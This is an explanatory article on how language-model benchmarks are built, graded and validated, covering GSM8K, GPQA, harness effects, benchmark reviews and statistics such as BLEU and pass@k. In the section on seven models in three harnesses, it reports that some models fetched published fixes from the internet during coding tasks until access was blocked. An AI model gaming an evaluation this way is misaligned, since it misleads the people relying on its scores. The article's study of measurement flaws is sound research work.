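# How benchmarks for language models are designed, scored and validated

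## What a benchmark is and how it produces a score

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply, as ChatGPT does. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule, and people use it to compare language models. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) add the condition that a community of researchers must adopt the dataset and scoring rule as a shared way to compare methods. That seems right, because a score means very little until there are other scores to compare it with.

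Almost everyone who reads the score on those hundred questions treats it as evidence of something broader, such as whether the model can reason or write software. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, breaks this inference into four parts. The phenomenon is the ability or tendency that the benchmark's makers want to measure. The task is what they have the model do. The metric is the rule that turns the model's responses into a number, and the claim is what somebody concludes about the phenomenon from that number.

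Bean and colleagues use GSM8K as their worked example. It is a set of about 8,500 school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the task is to solve the problems. The metric is exact match, which means a response passes if its final answer is identical to the reference answer, the one the makers consider correct. The claim varies with the reader, since a careful reader concludes from a 95% score that the model can solve nearly all school problems of this sort, while a less careful one concludes that it can reason. Bean and colleagues accept GSM8K as generally valid for the narrower claim and ask for more clarity about the broader one.

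The bigger claim is troublesome partly because "reasoning" is a loose word. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the difficulty of their problems to both interpreting the question and working through the steps. Nobody can tell from the score whether a model that misreads a question is bad at reasoning. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, think such gaps are normal in machine learning. They divide measurement into four levels: a background concept (roughly, everything people mean by "reasoning"), a systematized concept (an explicit definition), a measurement instrument, and the measurements themselves. They argue that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument without writing down a definition.

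### From prompt to average

In one GSM8K problem, Peter buys 20 popsicles at 25 cents each and 4 ice cream bars at 50 cents each, and the task is to find the total he pays in dollars. The popsicles cost $5 and the bars $2, so the reference answer is 7. Problems in the set take 2 to 8 steps, and Cobbe and colleagues judged that a bright middle school student should be able to solve them all. Contractors wrote the problems, and other contractors solved them from scratch. Where the answers differed, the team fixed or discarded the problem. In a further check on a smaller sample, answers still differed on 1.7% of the problems.

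A harness is the software that presents items to a model, gives it tools and limits, and collects its responses. The details of the set-up matter. *Model-Aware Data Selection from In-and-Out Information Interplay* (2026), a paper on choosing training data, describes a fairly ordinary one. The harness works through all 1,319 GSM8K test items and puts five solved examples from the training set before each one. (In a training problem reproduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, for a total of 72.) The harness then adds the label "Question" with the new problem, followed by the label "Answer" with nothing after it, and the model continues from there. The model can write at most 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), and it always picks the most likely next token. If it starts writing a new question,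 the harness cuts it off.

The model normally returns a few lines of arithmetic and then, if it has followed the pattern of the examples, four hash signs and a number. The choice to let the model write out its steps affects its score. When Cobbe and colleagues trained one of their smaller models to give only the final answer, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

Then comes the grader, which is whatever decides if a response passes. Here it is a matching rule. It takes the number after the hash signs, strips out commas, dollar signs and a final period, and compares the remainder with the reference answer. The item gets a mark of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For n items with marks x₁ to xₙ, the benchmark score is the plain average:

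score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

On GSM8K, then, each item is worth a little under 0.08 of a percentage point.

That procedure involves no judgement about mathematics, so it can mark correct answers wrong. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, found this happening with the popsicle problem when they searched for faulty items in results from HELM, a large public comparison of language models. The grader took the last number in each response. It failed a response that gave Peter's bill as "$7.00" and passed one that gave it as "7", although the question writes its prices with cents. Of the first 100 GSM8K items they inspected, about 30 were faulty, and in 93.3% of those the grading was at fault. The rest had ambiguous questions or wrong reference answers.

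Changing the extraction rule can replace one scoring problem with another. *vSkipper* (2026), a paper on speeding models up by skipping some of their layers, compares two extraction rules that come with the same harness. One takes the last number in a response. The modified model often stated its confidence after its answer, so this rule recorded a response of 594 followed by "Confidence: 95%" as 95. The stricter rule, which requires hash signs followed by a bare number, found no usable answer in about a fifth of the *unmodified* model's responses. The modification lowered the score by 5.5 points under the last-number rule but raised it by 5.3 under the strict one. A reader who saw only one of these figures could not tell that the direction of the change depended on the extraction rule.

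A matching rule can also credit flawed reasoning because it checks only the final answer. Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions reach the correct answer this way.

Matching rules are the most common of four kinds of grader. The second kind, a test program, runs the code in the response and checks what it does, as in HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The third is a human grader, who reads the response and rates it, or picks the better of two. The fourth is a judge model, a language model that does the human grader's job. It is cheaper than a person, but its grading also needs to be checked.

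### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. A model's score is reliable if it hardly changes when the model is tested again, given a new batch of similar problems, or graded by another person. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the phenomenon. It depends more on the claim than on the test, since the same GSM8K score could be good evidence about school arithmetic and poor evidence about legal reasoning.

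A score can be highly reliable and still measure the wrong thing. For example, a model might get every sum right but always write money with two decimals. If the grader rejects "7.00" when the expected answer is "7", the model fails every problem whose answer is a whole number of dollars. If the model also always picks the most likely next token, ten runs will produce essentially the same failures, so the score will be consistent but wrong as a measure of arithmetic. More runs won't help, because averaging removes only errors that vary from run to run. A score that varies widely between runs can't support much of a claim either. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, therefore treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient.

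How would anyone check validity, then? Psychologists have worked on this problem for decades, mostly for traits such as personality that nobody can observe directly, and AI researchers have borrowed their vocabulary. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) sets out the main kinds of evidence, which come down to four questions:

- Content validity: do the items cover the whole phenomenon? A test of "mathematical reasoning" that consists of school word problems leaves out geometry and proof.
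- Predictive validity: does the score forecast performance in real use? A medical exam has it if the models that score higher on the exam go on to give patients better advice.
- Convergent validity: does the score agree with other measures of the same thing? Two reasoning benchmarks should put roughly the same models on top.
- Discriminant validity: does the score stay apart from measures of different things? A test of social bias shouldn't rank models the way a reasoning test does.

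BBQ is a benchmark for social bias. One of its items says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't say. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models across a large collection of benchmarks and found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with reasoning scores than with other bias scores. By contrast, tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests do seem to measure something different from tests of over-refusal, which check whether it also refuses harmless ones. Models that do well on the first kind tend to do badly on the second.

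Checks of this kind are usually weaker for AI benchmarks than for psychological tests. The classical method compares a new test with an old one that researchers have already validated, and Desai and colleagues point out that few if any AI benchmarks have had such validation. If two reasoning benchmarks disagree, one or both may be bad, or each may capture a legitimate but different idea of reasoning.

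### A short history

Benchmarks began as a way to compare computers before buying them. Raji and colleagues trace the practice to commercial reports of 1962 that compared machines on prototype tasks, and by 1976 the US government was running standard test programs on computers before purchasing them. In the 1980s, researchers at IBM and at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, applied a similar approach to speech recognition and machine translation. Teams received the same training data and competed on a common task, and a referee scored their entries. In a 1987 DARPA test of speech transcription, the most advanced AI systems failed to beat simple statistical methods, which helped dry up funding for years, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

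Translation is harder to score than speech transcription because a sentence has many good translations. BLEU, which IBM researchers published in 2002, handles this by counting how many short runs of words in a machine's translation also occur in human translations. This made scoring cheap and perfectly repeatable, but good translations that used unexpected words scored badly, so here too reliability was easier to achieve than validity.

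Shared question sets came next. GLUE (2018) combined nine language tasks into one score, and MMLU (2020) contained about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Raji and colleagues objected that people treated scores on collections like GLUE as measures of general language understanding, which no finite set of specific tasks could measure. Models also kept improving until the questions became too easy. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues estimated, by what they called a naive extrapolation, that a model with ordinary training would need 10¹⁶ parameters to reach 80% on GSM8K, more than 50,000 times as many as the largest model they tested. By early 2025 the leading models scored about 95%, as Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) report in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, and some developers had stopped including GSM8K in their announcements. Researchers responded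 with harder questions, moving from school problems to graduate-level science. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026) built a more difficult exam because models now exceed 90% on MMLU, as they explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

By 2023 many people were using models for conversation, advice and drafting, where there is no reference answer to match. Chatbot Arena, which opened that year, shows visitors two anonymous responses and asks them to vote. MT-Bench, from the same year, uses a judge model to compare responses. Around the same time, researchers began testing agents, which are models that act by clicking, typing commands or editing files. They test agents in simulated websites, computers, databases or workplaces. In WebShop (2022), for instance, a model shops in a mock online store. The grader in such a test can check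 the model's actions instead of relying on what it wrote.

For most of this history, a misleading score mainly misled researchers, but many more people now rely on scores. Developers test models for safety problems before deployment and publish scores at release. Truong and colleagues observe that benchmark results guide investment as well as engineering effort, and Desai and colleagues add that they inform adoption decisions and regulatory assessments. Government oversight of AI also relies on benchmarks. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026), in Issues in Science and Technology, criticises this reliance because the tests miss how models "perform for the test". Benchmarks are also used in purchasing again, as they were in 1976, when buyers wanted to know how fast a machine could process files. Buyers today may want to know whether a model is fair, but Desai and colleagues found that the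 only fairness figure in many recent commercial releases is accuracy on BBQ.

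## How benchmarks are built, and what reviews of them found

Building a benchmark takes roughly seven steps. The makers define the phenomenon they want to measure, decide which tasks count as instances of it, write or sample items from those tasks, check the reference answers, filter the items for difficulty, choose which items to publish, and set the protocol, meaning the conditions under which a model takes the test. GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues released in 2023, is a good example because much of its design concerns checking and filtering. It has 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry, according to Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation for one implementation of the test.

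### From a phenomenon to a set of items

GPQA stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A", so the benchmark is meant to measure something like the ability to answer hard science questions that a web search won't settle. Vals AI, a company that tests models, goes further on its *GPQA Diamond* results page and describes the questions as requiring deep understanding and reasoning. The blog *From the New World* argues that calling GPQA a reasoning benchmark misrepresents it, because a high score shows something closer to very good information retrieval.

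One question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which of four energy differences would let someone tell the states apart. A physicist will remember that the shorter a state lasts, the less sharply defined its energy is. The answer then takes one division, and only one of the four options is large enough. Most of the difficulty is in knowing the relation, so the objection seems fair for this question, but less fair for one of the worked examples that evaluators show to models. That example is about a pellet of iron dissolved in acid, and the solver has to notice that a second reaction starts once the first has used up the iron.

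The set of relevant tasks is harder to define when the phenomenon is broad. Raji and colleagues object to "general" benchmarks for this reason, comparing them to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. The museum has a room for things you find on a wall and a room for carrots, and its door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that if these benchmarks really tested general ability, their makers would have chosen the tasks systematically or from a theory of that ability. Instead, they see tasks built from whatever data was available. One defence of GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, is that people who know a language can use it for any task, so it is worth testing whether a model can apply what it learned on one task to another. Raji and colleagues accept that this could be a well-defined thing to measure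 and don't deny that such benchmarks are useful, but they object to calling the result general.

The items are then a sample from the space. Bean and colleagues say benchmark makers can choose items at random, choose them deliberately to cover the space, apply a rule such as taking every recent article on some subject, or use whatever already exists, which is called convenience sampling. AIME, a mathematics exam that bars calculators, shows the risk of convenience sampling. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model does with large numbers. GPQA's makers had experts write new questions, which avoids inheriting such quirks, but the sample still depends on what those experts thought of.

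GPQA checked its answers by giving the questions to other experts in the same field, who chose the reference answer 65% of the time. Many of the misses were slips on very hard questions, but discounting those raises agreement only to 74%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter check when rewriting the instructions for a set of programming tasks. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote the program from the new instruction alone. The team kept the rewrite only if that program passed the hidden tests. Rereading is a weaker check because an instruction with a gap in it can look complete to anyone who already knows the solution.

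The difficulty filter in GPQA is a group of non-experts, skilled people from other fields. They had access to the web and still got only 34% right, as Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports, when guessing among four options would give 25%. GPQA Diamond, the subset that most people now mean by "GPQA", consists of the 198 questions that experts answered correctly and at most one of three non-experts did. Three people make a coarse filter. Suppose each non-expert has a 60% chance of getting some question right. The probability that at most one of them does is

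0.4³ + 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² ≈ 0.35

so about a third of such questions would get through, even though most non-experts can answer them.

The filter also makes the human baseline easy to misread. Artificial Analysis prints the experts' 65% score beside its Diamond results, but that score comes from the larger set. It can't be their score on Diamond's 198 questions, because a question entered Diamond only if experts answered it correctly. A model that gets 70% on Diamond has therefore not necessarily beaten the experts.

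The test no longer separates the best models. The top score that Artificial Analysis lists is 96.3%, by GPT-6 Astra, or about seven wrong answers, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that runs many benchmarks, attributes the problem to using text-only questions that are easy to grade and that human experts can answer within several hours. It recommends giving up at least one of those features, for instance by asking questions that no human can yet answer.

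GPQA's questions are public, so anyone can rerun the test, but the questions can also end up in training data. For this reason, some benchmark makers keep part of a test private. Private items can still be exposed, because an evaluator who tests a model over the internet has to send them to whoever hosts it. Epoch AI notes that the model developer's own service often gives weaker guarantees about data security than other hosts do.

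### How the protocol changes a score

Even a test as simple as GPQA can be set up in different ways. Epoch AI compared four public software libraries that run GPQA Diamond, and each used a different set-up. Some include an instruction to think step by step, and some prescribe the exact form of the last line. The default temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next token, ranges from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on one open model, gpt-oss, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference of about 12 questions. Repeated runs of an unchanged set-up varied by about as much, so there is no good evidence that the wording mattered here. Epoch AI adds that wording mattered more with older models.

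The answer format can greatly affect scores. *Augur* (2026), which describes a system for rehearsing how people might react to product and policy changes, reports a test of three models on 11 cases, each with five permitted verdicts. With the prompt from the finished product, the models scored between 54.5% and 72.7%. With a generic prompt, they proposed sensible-sounding actions that weren't among the five, and one model fell from 72.7% to zero. Eleven cases is a very small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop from eight correct answers to none. That model had received extra training on the product's prompt, which apparently made its answers depend on that format.

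Another choice is whether to include worked examples in the prompt. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports an experiment on τ-bench, in which a model handles customer-service requests from a simulated user. Adding examples tripled the gap between two Claude models. GPT-4o's success rate varied by up to 0.267 across the four harness settings tried. But the experiment used only 15 tasks, so 0.267 is a difference of four tasks, and chance variation between single attempts was about two tasks. The examples may also reveal answers, because another team found that some of τ-bench's official examples overlap with its test items.

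The number of attempts affects a model's score if one success is enough for credit. A model that solves an item with probability *p* on each independent try will solve it at least once in *k* tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. At *p* = 0.5, four tries raise the chance of success from 50% to 94%. Averaging over several runs instead makes the score less variable without raising it. Evaluators usually run GPQA Diamond between 8 and 32 times and take the average.

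Token limits can cut a model off before it answers. Epoch AI found that the larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens per response for a proper test on GPQA Diamond, so it dropped the hosting companies that allowed fewer. With another host, the setting for how long to reason never reached the model, so all three settings produced the same score. Someone who saw only these scores might have concluded that extra reasoning doesn't help.

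When a model carries out tasks on a computer, the memory and processing power available also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, under six limits on these resources. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Up to three times the recommended resources, the increase mostly prevented crashes in attempts that would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the model began to succeed with approaches that the tighter limits ruled out, such as installing large software packages. The effect was only 1.54 percentage points on SWE-bench, where the model fixes faults in real software projects. Terminal-Bench's developers have since used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0.

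Harnesses are reputed to have larger effects. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety ran OpenAI's models in a bare command-line harness and again in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. GPT-5.4's score rose from 50.5% to 54.7%, and that of the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano rose from 37.4% to 52.1%, so the gap between them shrank from 13.1 points to 2.6. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51.4% in the bare harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that the same model scored 45.9% on the same benchmark in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code.

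### Seven models in three harnesses

Most such comparisons run each combination only once, so nobody can say how much of the gap would have appeared between two runs of the same combination. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) controlled for this by running the same model in the same harness again. They tested seven models in three harnesses. The mini-SWE-agent harness gives the model a command line and little else. Claude Code and OpenCode add long instructions and tools for searching and editing files, and they automatically shorten the history when it grows too long. The tasks came mainly from SWE-bench Verified, a screened version of SWE-bench. Liu and Han blocked internet access after finding that the DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix in 71% of their early attempts.

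Four of the models attempted the larger and easier group of 445 tasks. These are the percentages they solved, with a second figure where Liu and Han repeated the run:

| Harness | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 69.7 | 78.2 | 82.7, 84.0 | 95.1 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 71.5, 70.3 | 79.3 | 82.7, 80.9 | 93.1 |
| OpenCode | 66.6 | 70.1 | 82.9, 84.3 | 93.4 |

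For eight of the twelve pairings in this table, the data rule out a difference of more than 5 points. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness typically altered the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Changing the model altered 26%. The DeepSeek column shows how a single run can mislead. The three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other in the first run, but in the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a difference that was statistically significant when taken alone.

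The clearest exception is Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode. A token limit probably explains part of this. When a response hits the limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue and OpenCode doesn't, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way in OpenCode failed. Raising the limit increased successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146, which is suggestive but not statistically significant. OpenCode isn't a worse harness in general, because with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks it scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent. The harness could affect cost much more than scores, though this also depended on the model. On the hardest tasks, the most expensive harness cost 8% more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, and three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. Dan and colleagues also found that the harness affected cost more than accuracy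 for open-weight models.

Some of the larger gaps reported elsewhere are probably noise, and others may come from how well the harness was connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. Models also seem likely to do better in harnesses they trained with, which could help explain the Codex results, though the Center for AI Safety didn't test that.

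The harness's effect on rankings also depends on the type of task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different harnesses agree when they rank the same models, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks models to reproduce published research, and 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a web-browsing test. The second estimate is very uncertain (from about 0 to 0.58), but even at the upper end, a ranking from one harness would be an unreliable guide to how the models compare. Results are more consistent for plain question answering. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores with its independent runs and found that most agreed closely.

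### What reviewers found when they read the papers

Those experiments each cover a few benchmarks. To learn how benchmarks are generally made, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and filtering with a language model reduced them to 522. A team of 29 reviewers then kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and recorded how each benchmark defined, sampled and scored what it measured.

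Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 articles, which gives a check on the coding. The measure of agreement was a kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance. If *p* is the share of matching answers and *q* the number of options, then

κ = (*p* − 1/*q*) / (1 − 1/*q*)

so 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The average over 30 questions was 0.524. On a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to two reviewers agreeing about 76% of the time. The percentages that follow are therefore rough, and a gap of a few points between two of them means little.

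Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined their phenomenon, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as definitions of terms like "harmlessness" tend to be. About 41% of the benchmarks therefore had a widely agreed definition. Convenience sampling supplied all the items in 12.3% of benchmarks and some in another 27.0%. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Exact match was at least part of the scoring in 81.3%. This is fine for items with one short correct answer, but it makes many scores depend on an extraction rule like the one that failed Peter's "$7.00". Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

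From this Bean and colleagues drew eight recommendations:

1. Define the phenomenon, say what the definition leaves out, and measure its component skills separately.
2. Measure only that phenomenon. If the test demands a strict output format, for example, check separately whether models can produce it.
3. Choose items that represent the whole space of tasks, ideally by random sampling or by sampling from each part of the space.
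4. When reusing an older dataset, explain what has changed and report its known weaknesses.
5. Prepare for contamination by testing for it and holding some items back.
6. Report the sample size and the uncertainty of scores, and compare models statistically.
7. Study the errors, to see whether models fail because they lack the ability in question or for some unrelated reason.
8. Argue for the benchmark's validity, from the definition through the tasks and metric to the final claim.

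They don't expect any benchmark to meet every point, and suggest that makers explain the ones they skip. Several would be hard to meet. For example, random sampling requires a list, or at least a clear description, of every question that could be asked, and nobody has one for "reasoning".

An earlier review, *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), examined fewer benchmarks in more detail. The team interviewed more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers, and drew up 46 criteria covering design, implementation, documentation and maintenance. At least two team members then scored each of 24 benchmarks, giving 0, 5, 10 or 15 points per criterion. They found large differences in quality, and most of the benchmarks neither reported statistical significance nor made their results easy to replicate. The finding on statistical significance agrees with the 16.0% in Bean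 and colleagues' much larger sample. The BetterBench scores need some care in interpretation, because many of the criteria concern convenience and record-keeping. For example, code comments and a report of statistical significance are both documentation criteria, so a benchmark without a significance report could make up the points with well-commented code. Reuel and colleagues also left out properties that outsiders can't easily verify, such as how easily a developer could raise the score without improving the ability.

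The third review, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), collected criticism of benchmarks instead of benchmarks themselves. Eriksson and colleagues work at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and wrote partly for policymakers, since several provisions of the EU's AI Act rely on benchmarks. They started with well-cited critical papers and followed the citations in both directions to find about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that mainly discuss the limitations of benchmarks. Their nine groups of problems include several that a checklist would miss, such as commercial pressure to report record scores and the habit of testing a model once, by itself, when in practice it will interact with people and other software. But a collection of critical papers can't show how common a problem is, and this one excluded papers that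 only propose new benchmarks, which are the papers Bean and colleagues counted.

These reviews describe how benchmarks are built, so they can't be used to determine how far a particular score is wrong. A benchmark with a vague definition and a convenience sample might still rank models correctly. Reference answers could also contain errors that no reviewer would notice from reading the paper, even in a benchmark that meets every recommendation. The counts depend on what benchmark makers reported, so the 84% includes any team that ran a statistical test but didn't mention it. The 445 articles stop at the end of 2024, too early to include Terminal-Bench 4.0 or SWE-Bench Pro V2, and they leave out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

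## Scoring rules and statistical error

Some errors in a benchmark score follow from arithmetic alone. The scoring rule determines which correct responses are marked wrong and which changes in a model the score exaggerates. The number of items and tries determines how much of the gap between two models' scores could be luck.

### Exact match and multiple choice

Exact match, the rule in the popsicle example, gives item *i* the mark

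xᵢ = 1 if clean(responseᵢ) = clean(referenceᵢ), otherwise 0

Whether an answer passes can depend on the clean-up step. Peter's "$7.00" would have passed if that step had converted both answers to numbers. But the same conversion would be a mistake in a question about software versions, because Python 3.1 and Python 3.10 are different versions that convert to the same number.

There are two common ways to score a multiple-choice item. Suppose the correct option is B, and a model gives the letters A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10. One method marks the letter the model generates. If the model always picks its most likely token, it answers A and scores 0. If it samples according to its probabilities, it answers B and scores 1 on 35% of tries. The other method records the probability the model gave to B, 0.35, which is also the model's expected score when it samples.

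Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using the probability the model assigns to the correct letter as the score where possible, because this removes the randomness of sampling a single letter. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which evaluators don't always have. It also doesn't suit a model that writes out its reasoning first, since the probability of the final letter then depends on the reasoning in that particular response.

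### Word overlap

BLEU, the translation metric from 2002, gives partial credit for shared words. For a single reference translation the formula is

BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of words in the response that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the same share for runs of two words, and so on up to four. A word or run counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, so repeating "the" extra times doesn't raise the score. The factor b penalises short responses. It is 1 if the response has at least as many words as the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r and c are the numbers of words in the reference and the response.

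The table shows scores for two possible translations, measured against the reference "the committee postponed the vote until next week". One has the wrong date, and the other is correct but worded differently.

| Response | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the committee postponed the vote until next month | 7/8 | 6/7 | 5/6 | 4/5 | 0.84 |
| the panel put the vote off until next week | 6/9 | 3/8 | 1/7 | 0/6 | 0 |

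The correct translation scores zero because it shares no run of four words with the reference, and the formula multiplies its terms, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. Translation researchers usually add up the counts over a whole document, where a zero is rare, and some software replaces the zero with a small number. But the correct translation would still rank lower if the formula stopped at runs of three words, scoring 0.33 against 0.85 for the other translation.

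Word overlap works even less well for programs. *VerilogEval* (2023), a benchmark for code that describes computer chips, compares BLEU scores for correct and incorrect solutions to two problems. The scores overlap too much for BLEU to clearly separate right from wrong. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced HumanEval, explains that word overlap works poorly for programs because a huge number of different programs do the same thing as the reference solution.

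HumanEval scores code by running it on tests. If the problem is to return the largest number in a list, a test might call the program on 3, 9 and 2 and check that it returns 9. A wrong program can still pass. For example, a program that starts from zero and keeps any larger number it meets would pass this test, but it would return 0 instead of −2 for a list containing only −5 and −2. HumanEval+, a later version, adds roughly 764 tests to each problem to catch such errors, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026).

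### One success in k tries, or k successes

A programmer with a good set of tests can generate several programs and keep one that works. This is the case for pass@k, the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds. The obvious way to measure it is to make k tries per item and see if any passes, but then each item yields a single yes or no, and the score varies a lot between runs. HumanEval's makers instead generated n = 200 programs per problem, counted the c that passed, and worked out how often a random k of those n would all be failures. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k tries from n, and C(n − c, k) ways to choose only failures, so for each item

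pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

For an item with 3 successes in 10 tries, the estimated chance that at least one of k = 5 tries succeeds is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over all items.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. Any k tries chosen from the n are k independent tries, so they all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the model's true success rate on the item. Estimates made by putting the observed success rate straight into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ are too low on average. Here, the observed rate of 3 in 10 would give 0.83.

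The estimator works only for k up to n, the number of tries per item. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that adding more items doesn't remove this limit. Suppose a model gets one try per item and solves half of them. Its pass@2 is 75% if it has a 50% chance on every item, but only 50% if it always solves half the items and never solves the rest. One try per item can't distinguish these cases, even with a million items. Extrapolating beyond n therefore requires an assumption about how success rates vary across items. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) works through one family of assumptions, the beta distributions. In the simplest case, success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and pass@10 is 91%, compared with 99.9% if every item had a 50% chance.

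A company whose model handles refunds can't keep the best of eight conversations, because every one of them is with a customer. For such uses Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k, the probability that all k tries succeed. The same counting argument gives

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If a model succeeds 90% of the time on every item and the tries are independent, it succeeds eight times in a row with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43%. But 90% is usually an average over items that differ in difficulty, and that can change the result a great deal:

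| What lies behind a 90% average | At least one success in 8 | Eight successes in 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Every item has a 90% chance | over 99.9% | 43% |
| Half the items have a 100% chance, half 80% | over 99.9% | 58% |
| Nine in ten items always succeed, one in ten never does | 90% | 90% |

For a given average success rate, differences in difficulty between items always raise pass^k and lower pass@k. The effect can be large. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o completed about 61% of their retail tasks on a single try and about 25% in all eight of eight tries. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been about 2%. So the model was unreliable on many tasks, but it must have almost always completed a good number of others.

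### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) applies pass^k to questions that people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change names, order or layout but keep the logic. Four people tried each original without a calculator or a search engine, and the Google team kept a family only if at least three of them got the original right. The team also kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had failed.

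Eighteen models then tried every question six times. The strictest score is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which means sixteen successes out of sixteen. These are the results for four of the models, in percent:

| Model | One try | At least one of 4 tries | All 4 tries | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
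| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 94.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 83.6 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one try and averaged 86% on the strictest measure, which magnifies small differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind on the strictest measure. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of its tries, and those refusals alone lowered its score on the strictest measure by 4.4 points.

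Kelly and colleagues conclude that top models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because they solve nearly every family at least once. This is a lenient test, since one success in sixteen is enough even if the model always fails one of the four questions. GPT-6.2 Astra seems to show roughly this pattern of repeated failure. Its first three scores in the table are almost identical, so when it fails a question it usually fails on every try. If its failures had been random, it would have got through sixteen tries only about 70% of the time. Averaged over all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

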